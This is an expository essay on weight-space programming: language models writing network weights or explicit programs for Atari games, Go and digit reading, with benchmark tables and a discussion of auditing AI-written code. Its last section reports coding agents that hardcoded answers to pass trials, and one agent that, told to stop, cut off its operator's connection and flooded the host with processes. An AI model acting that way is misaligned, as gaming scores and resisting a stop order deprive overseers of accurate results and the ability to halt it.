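The controller still relies on statistical learning while it runs, because it calls trained networks to find objects in the camera image and suggest grasps. Its code checks the networks' outputs, for example by rejecting an object of implausible size or a grasp the arm can't reach. The experiment therefore shows that explicit code can be better than a trained network at deciding how to move, but it provides little evidence about whether code could also interpret the camera image. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) mentions another controller,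 written by a coding agent using Claude Fable, that pushes a T-shaped block into place without any demonstrations.

### Writing programs as weights

The MIT experiments on weight-space programming expressed explicit rules as neural networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the rules of three miniature Atari games. Astra wrote a network for each in a single reply, without running any code or playing the game. The table compares the average scores of Astra's networks over 1,000 games with those of networks the team trained for 500 million steps by reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

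| Game | Astra's written network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

A simplified version of Breakout shows how a rule can become weights. Suppose the board has ten columns, numbered 0 to 9, and each cell has an input that is 1 if the paddle is there and 0 otherwise. If a unit gives each cell in the bottom row a weight equal to its column number, its output is the paddle's column, p. Another unit finds the column b where the ball will land. It gives each cell a weight equal to the landing column for a ball in that cell. For a ball moving diagonally down to the right, three rows above the paddle and in column 3, that weight is 6. The next layer scores the three possible moves:

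- Right: 1,000 × (b − p)
- Left: 1,000 × (p − b)
- Stay: 500

If the ball will land in column 6 and the paddle is in column 4, the scores are 2,000, −2,000 and 500, so the paddle moves right. When the paddle reaches column 6, staying scores 500 and the other moves score 0.

Astra's real network works in a similar way. Goworek and colleagues found that two of its units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land, including after bounces off the walls. The other 26 units in the first layer do nothing, and the network uses no information about the bricks. Astra also wrote networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. These networks scored about 515 on average, so Astra was probably not recalling a network from its training data.

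Astra used Python to set 1.5 million weights in a network that plays Go on a small 9 × 9 board. The network tracks features that human players use, such as whether a group of stones is one move from capture. In one version of the experiment, Astra could not run the network before submitting it. In another, it could do up to 50 practice runs and use the results to revise the weights.

| Opponent | Games won with no practice runs | Games won with 50 practice runs |
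|---|---|---|
| Two small trained networks | 54% to 55% | 81% to 84% |
| A trained network of the same size | 26% to 43% | 70% to 79% |

Astra's network could beat the same-sized opponent, which had trained on 20.5 million games, and this is impressive given how little Astra's network had practiced. But without any practice runs, Astra's network lost most of its games against that opponent.

Astra also edited an existing small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often got stuck repeating itself on mathematics problems. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and the model's score on a standard test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of the gain came from reducing the repetition; a different small model that rarely repeated itself improved only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) showed that a conventional optimization method could fix the repetition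 in a couple of minutes, compared with about eight hours for Astra, while changing an eighth as many weights.

### The missing comparison with code

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praised the MIT team for releasing complete logs but found three weaknesses in the game experiments. The trained opponents came from the team's own training runs, and the Go network never played an established Go program. Each game or practice budget had only one written network. Most importantly, the team had not tested the same rules written as ordinary code, so nobody could tell whether putting them into a network had helped.

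The Breakout baseline looks weak. Goworek and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a well-tuned version of the same training method scored about 679, although that study may have calculated scores differently. When they repeated the experiment, two of Astra's three Breakout networks matched or beat the original score, but the third scored about 40% lower. On Seaquest, Astra reached only 26, about half the MIT score.

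*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* soon supplied the missing comparison with code, testing models on 20 unpublished games. The models read the rules as source code and wrote weights for a fixed network, weights for a network of their own design, or a Python program. Each model received feedback on some levels, and its work was then tested on new ones.

| Model | Fixed network | Own network | Python program |
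|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

Every model did better with Python. Python also ran faster, taking 0.8 milliseconds per move, while a typical network the models designed took 36 on an ordinary processor. In those networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Many of them encoded logic directly. For example, multiplying two values that are each 0 or 1 gives 1 only if both are 1, which is logical AND.

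After training on the levels the models had seen, the fixed network solved at most 11% of new levels. The models could read the rules, while the trained networks saw only 15 to 30 starting positions per game, so this result does not show that writing is generally better than training. When the training data also included the test levels, the same network solved 90% of them, so suitable weights existed, but the original examples contained too little information to find them.

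Written networks turned out to be very fragile, which limits their use as starting points for further training. Random changes of about one ten-millionth of the typical weight cut success from 51% to 31%, and the first stage of ordinary reinforcement learning cut it to 4%. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares writing weights to writing machine code directly, which is impressive but works less well than writing source code and compiling it.

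When models can choose how to store knowledge, they tend to store it in a form people can read. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), models free to design their own systems put facts into a table with a fixed lookup procedure, so a person could find and correct a wrong entry. The best of these systems answered 54.4% of the test questions correctly, but ordinary trained language models were more accurate.

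### A digit reader made without fitting

Programs have an advantage in games with stated rules, so reading handwritten digits is a harder test. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a digit-reading network. Claude had to write code that calculated the weights from formulas or drawings, without fitting, regression or searching for good values. After each of up to 50 attempts, Claude saw the network's results on 10,000 labelled training images, including how often it mistook each digit for each of the others. Claude never saw the results on the separate test images.

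In three runs, the final networks got 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% of the test images right. The best run went through several stages:

| Attempt | What Claude had done by then | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawn line detectors and a template for each digit | 71% |
| 18 | Added and tested detectors for features such as loops and corners | 83% |
| 31 | Rebuilt the final layer from measurements of the training images | 89% |
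| 50 | Adjusted the result | 91.3% |

Researchers often built digit readers this way before deep learning, but a person designed the detectors. Ordinary training with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, reached about the same accuracy after 50 steps. The fully trained network in Goworek and colleagues' comparison reached 96.7%, but it had a different design and was trained on six times as many images.

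In the best run, Claude used 22 of its 50 attempts to take measurements. Toumbourou compares the scoring method to naive Bayes, a standard statistical technique that adds up separate pieces of evidence. If a loop detector responds to 90% of 0s and 5% of 1s, its response is 18 times as likely for a 0 as for a 1, so it adds ln 18, or about 2.9, to the score for 0 against 1. The percentages determine this weight, and someone has to count the detector's responses to get them.

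This is statistical learning, because Claude used data to set the weights so the network would do well on new images. The ban excluded some fitting methods but allowed Claude to estimate frequencies and calculate weights from them. Even the 83% result depended partly on data, because Claude had seen which digits the earlier versions confused. Only the first attempt, at 71%, used no feedback from the images, though Claude's knowledge of what digits look like came from its own training.

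Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a larger example of statistical learning that mostly does without gradient descent. A language model wrote a program that counted patterns in 31.8 billion tokens of text and stored the results in tables. These tables made up 97% of the new language model's stored data, and gradient descent produced the other 3%. The combined system predicted text better than a similar network without tables. Although the program is explicit, the model it produced is as statistical as IBM's translation system was, because the program filled it with statistics from a corpus.

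### Turning trained networks into code

Another way to get an explicit program is to train a network to solve a task and then translate its weights into code. Eric Michaud and colleagues automated this for small networks in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, then used a program to simplify each network and look for a small set of distinct states in its memory.

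Binary addition shows why this can work. A network that adds numbers one pair of digits at a time needs to store only whether to carry a 1. Each step therefore has three inputs, the two digits and the carry, with eight possible combinations. Once the method identifies which memory states represent "carry" and "no carry", a table with eight rows describes everything the network does. Michaud and colleagues' method produced working Python for 32 of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write programs directly, but it failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved.

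In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using this approach for a much more ambitious goal, controlling very powerful AI. They argued that people could do this only if they could prove that the AI met their safety requirements. Machine learning might discover useful knowledge, and other AI tools could then extract it as code and prove properties of the code. People wouldn't have to trust those tools, because a simple proof checker could verify the proofs.

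Nobody has come close to doing this for a large language model. Models can translate the Breakout network that Astra wrote back into exact Python, but that network started as a program. Networks produced by training are harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and then hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra identified the game and its nine holes from the weights, but incorrectly reported that the player catches moles by stepping on them.

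On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, so the team would focus instead on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team was making better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although these were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against a dangerous model.

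Better methods might still extract much more. But some networks may have no short equivalent in code, because they store a great many facts and small distinctions that don't follow from a few rules, and a faithful translation would have to include them all. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by asking a coding agent to write a new program for the same job and then testing it. The new program doesn't have to work the way the network does, so it doesn't explain how the network works, but it may be enough for a game or a robot.

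### Could a trained AI write an intelligence that uses no statistics?

If models can write better controllers than people can, a future model might write an entire general intelligence as an explicit program. That program could run without any trained weights, but creating it would still depend on statistical learning, because the model that wrote it learned from data. The experiments so far show that this is plausible for parts of intelligence whose rules someone can state or whose results a computer can score.

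Perception is the most obvious gap. Even Weng, who is enthusiastic about written rules, cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, the photograph-recognition test, in pure Python without a neural network. The robot controller still relied on trained vision, and Claude's digit reader needed measurements to get much past 80%. These results don't prove that written rules can't handle perception, because a more capable model with far more time might write millions of useful visual rules from what it already knows. A model could also copy a trained network's weights into a source file and call it a program, but those weights would still come from statistical learning.

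A general intelligence also has to deal with things its author didn't know, such as unfamiliar accents and objects invented after it was written. It could learn some of these things by asking questions, reading instructions or searching for a rule that fits a few examples, as AlexNot does on ARC puzzles. But it would often have to estimate something from many imperfect observations, such as how a new acquaintance pronounces a vowel or how often a supplier delivers late. Counting those observations and using the totals to predict the next case is statistical learning, even if every line of the code is readable. A system that couldn't do this would be worse at many ordinary tasks, and its designers would have little reason to forbid it.

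The more realistic possibility is a program that an AI writes in full but that can still learn from data when it needs to. It would start with explicit knowledge and could store what it learns later as tables or weights. This would be close to Turing's child machine with a large store of facts built in, except that an AI would write it.

Writing a generally intelligent program would also be harder than writing a controller for one game. Codex could improve its Breakout program because every change produced a score within minutes. General intelligence has no single score, and a program that does well on every available test may still fail on tasks the tests leave out. The weaker results on contest games with long rules are another reason for caution, although people will probably build better models than those of 2026.

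### Would anyone be able to read it?

Much of the appeal of an explicit program is that people could inspect it, so its length matters. Turing's guess of a billion binary digits comes to about three million lines of code, at 40 eight-bit characters per line. One reviewer checking 200 lines an hour would need nearly nine years of full-time work, but a team could divide the work. The Linux kernel is already several times as long as Turing's estimate.

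The knowledge in a modern language model could take up much more space. At two bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights could hold 200 billion bits, or about 625 million lines. Checking them at the same speed would take more than 1,700 person-years, nearly as much labour as went into Cyc. Many of those lines would be separate facts, such as birthplaces, which reviewers could sample instead of reading in full, but they could then miss a dangerous instruction hidden in the lines they skipped.

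Length is also only a rough guide to how hard code is to understand. Weng notes that 500 well-organized lines can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. XCON was tiny by these standards, but its rules were still hard to maintain. An AI author might organize its code better than people do, especially if its instructions reward clarity, but a search that rewards only performance does not select for readable programs.

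Inspecting a program matters more if the model that wrote it is not trustworthy. In early runs of Elmaaroufi and colleagues' robot experiments, the coding agents cheated by writing answers for particular trials into their programs. When the researchers told one agent to stop, it cut off the operator's connection and flooded the host computer with processes. In response, the researchers isolated the agents from the scoring system because they didn't think instructions alone would contain them.

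Other AI models could help review the code, and a proof checker could verify some of its properties even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable. People must be able to state these properties exactly, such as that a controller never commands a robot arm to move faster than a set limit. A proof checker couldn't confirm that a program always recognizes a handwritten 7, because a handwritten 7 has no exact definition.
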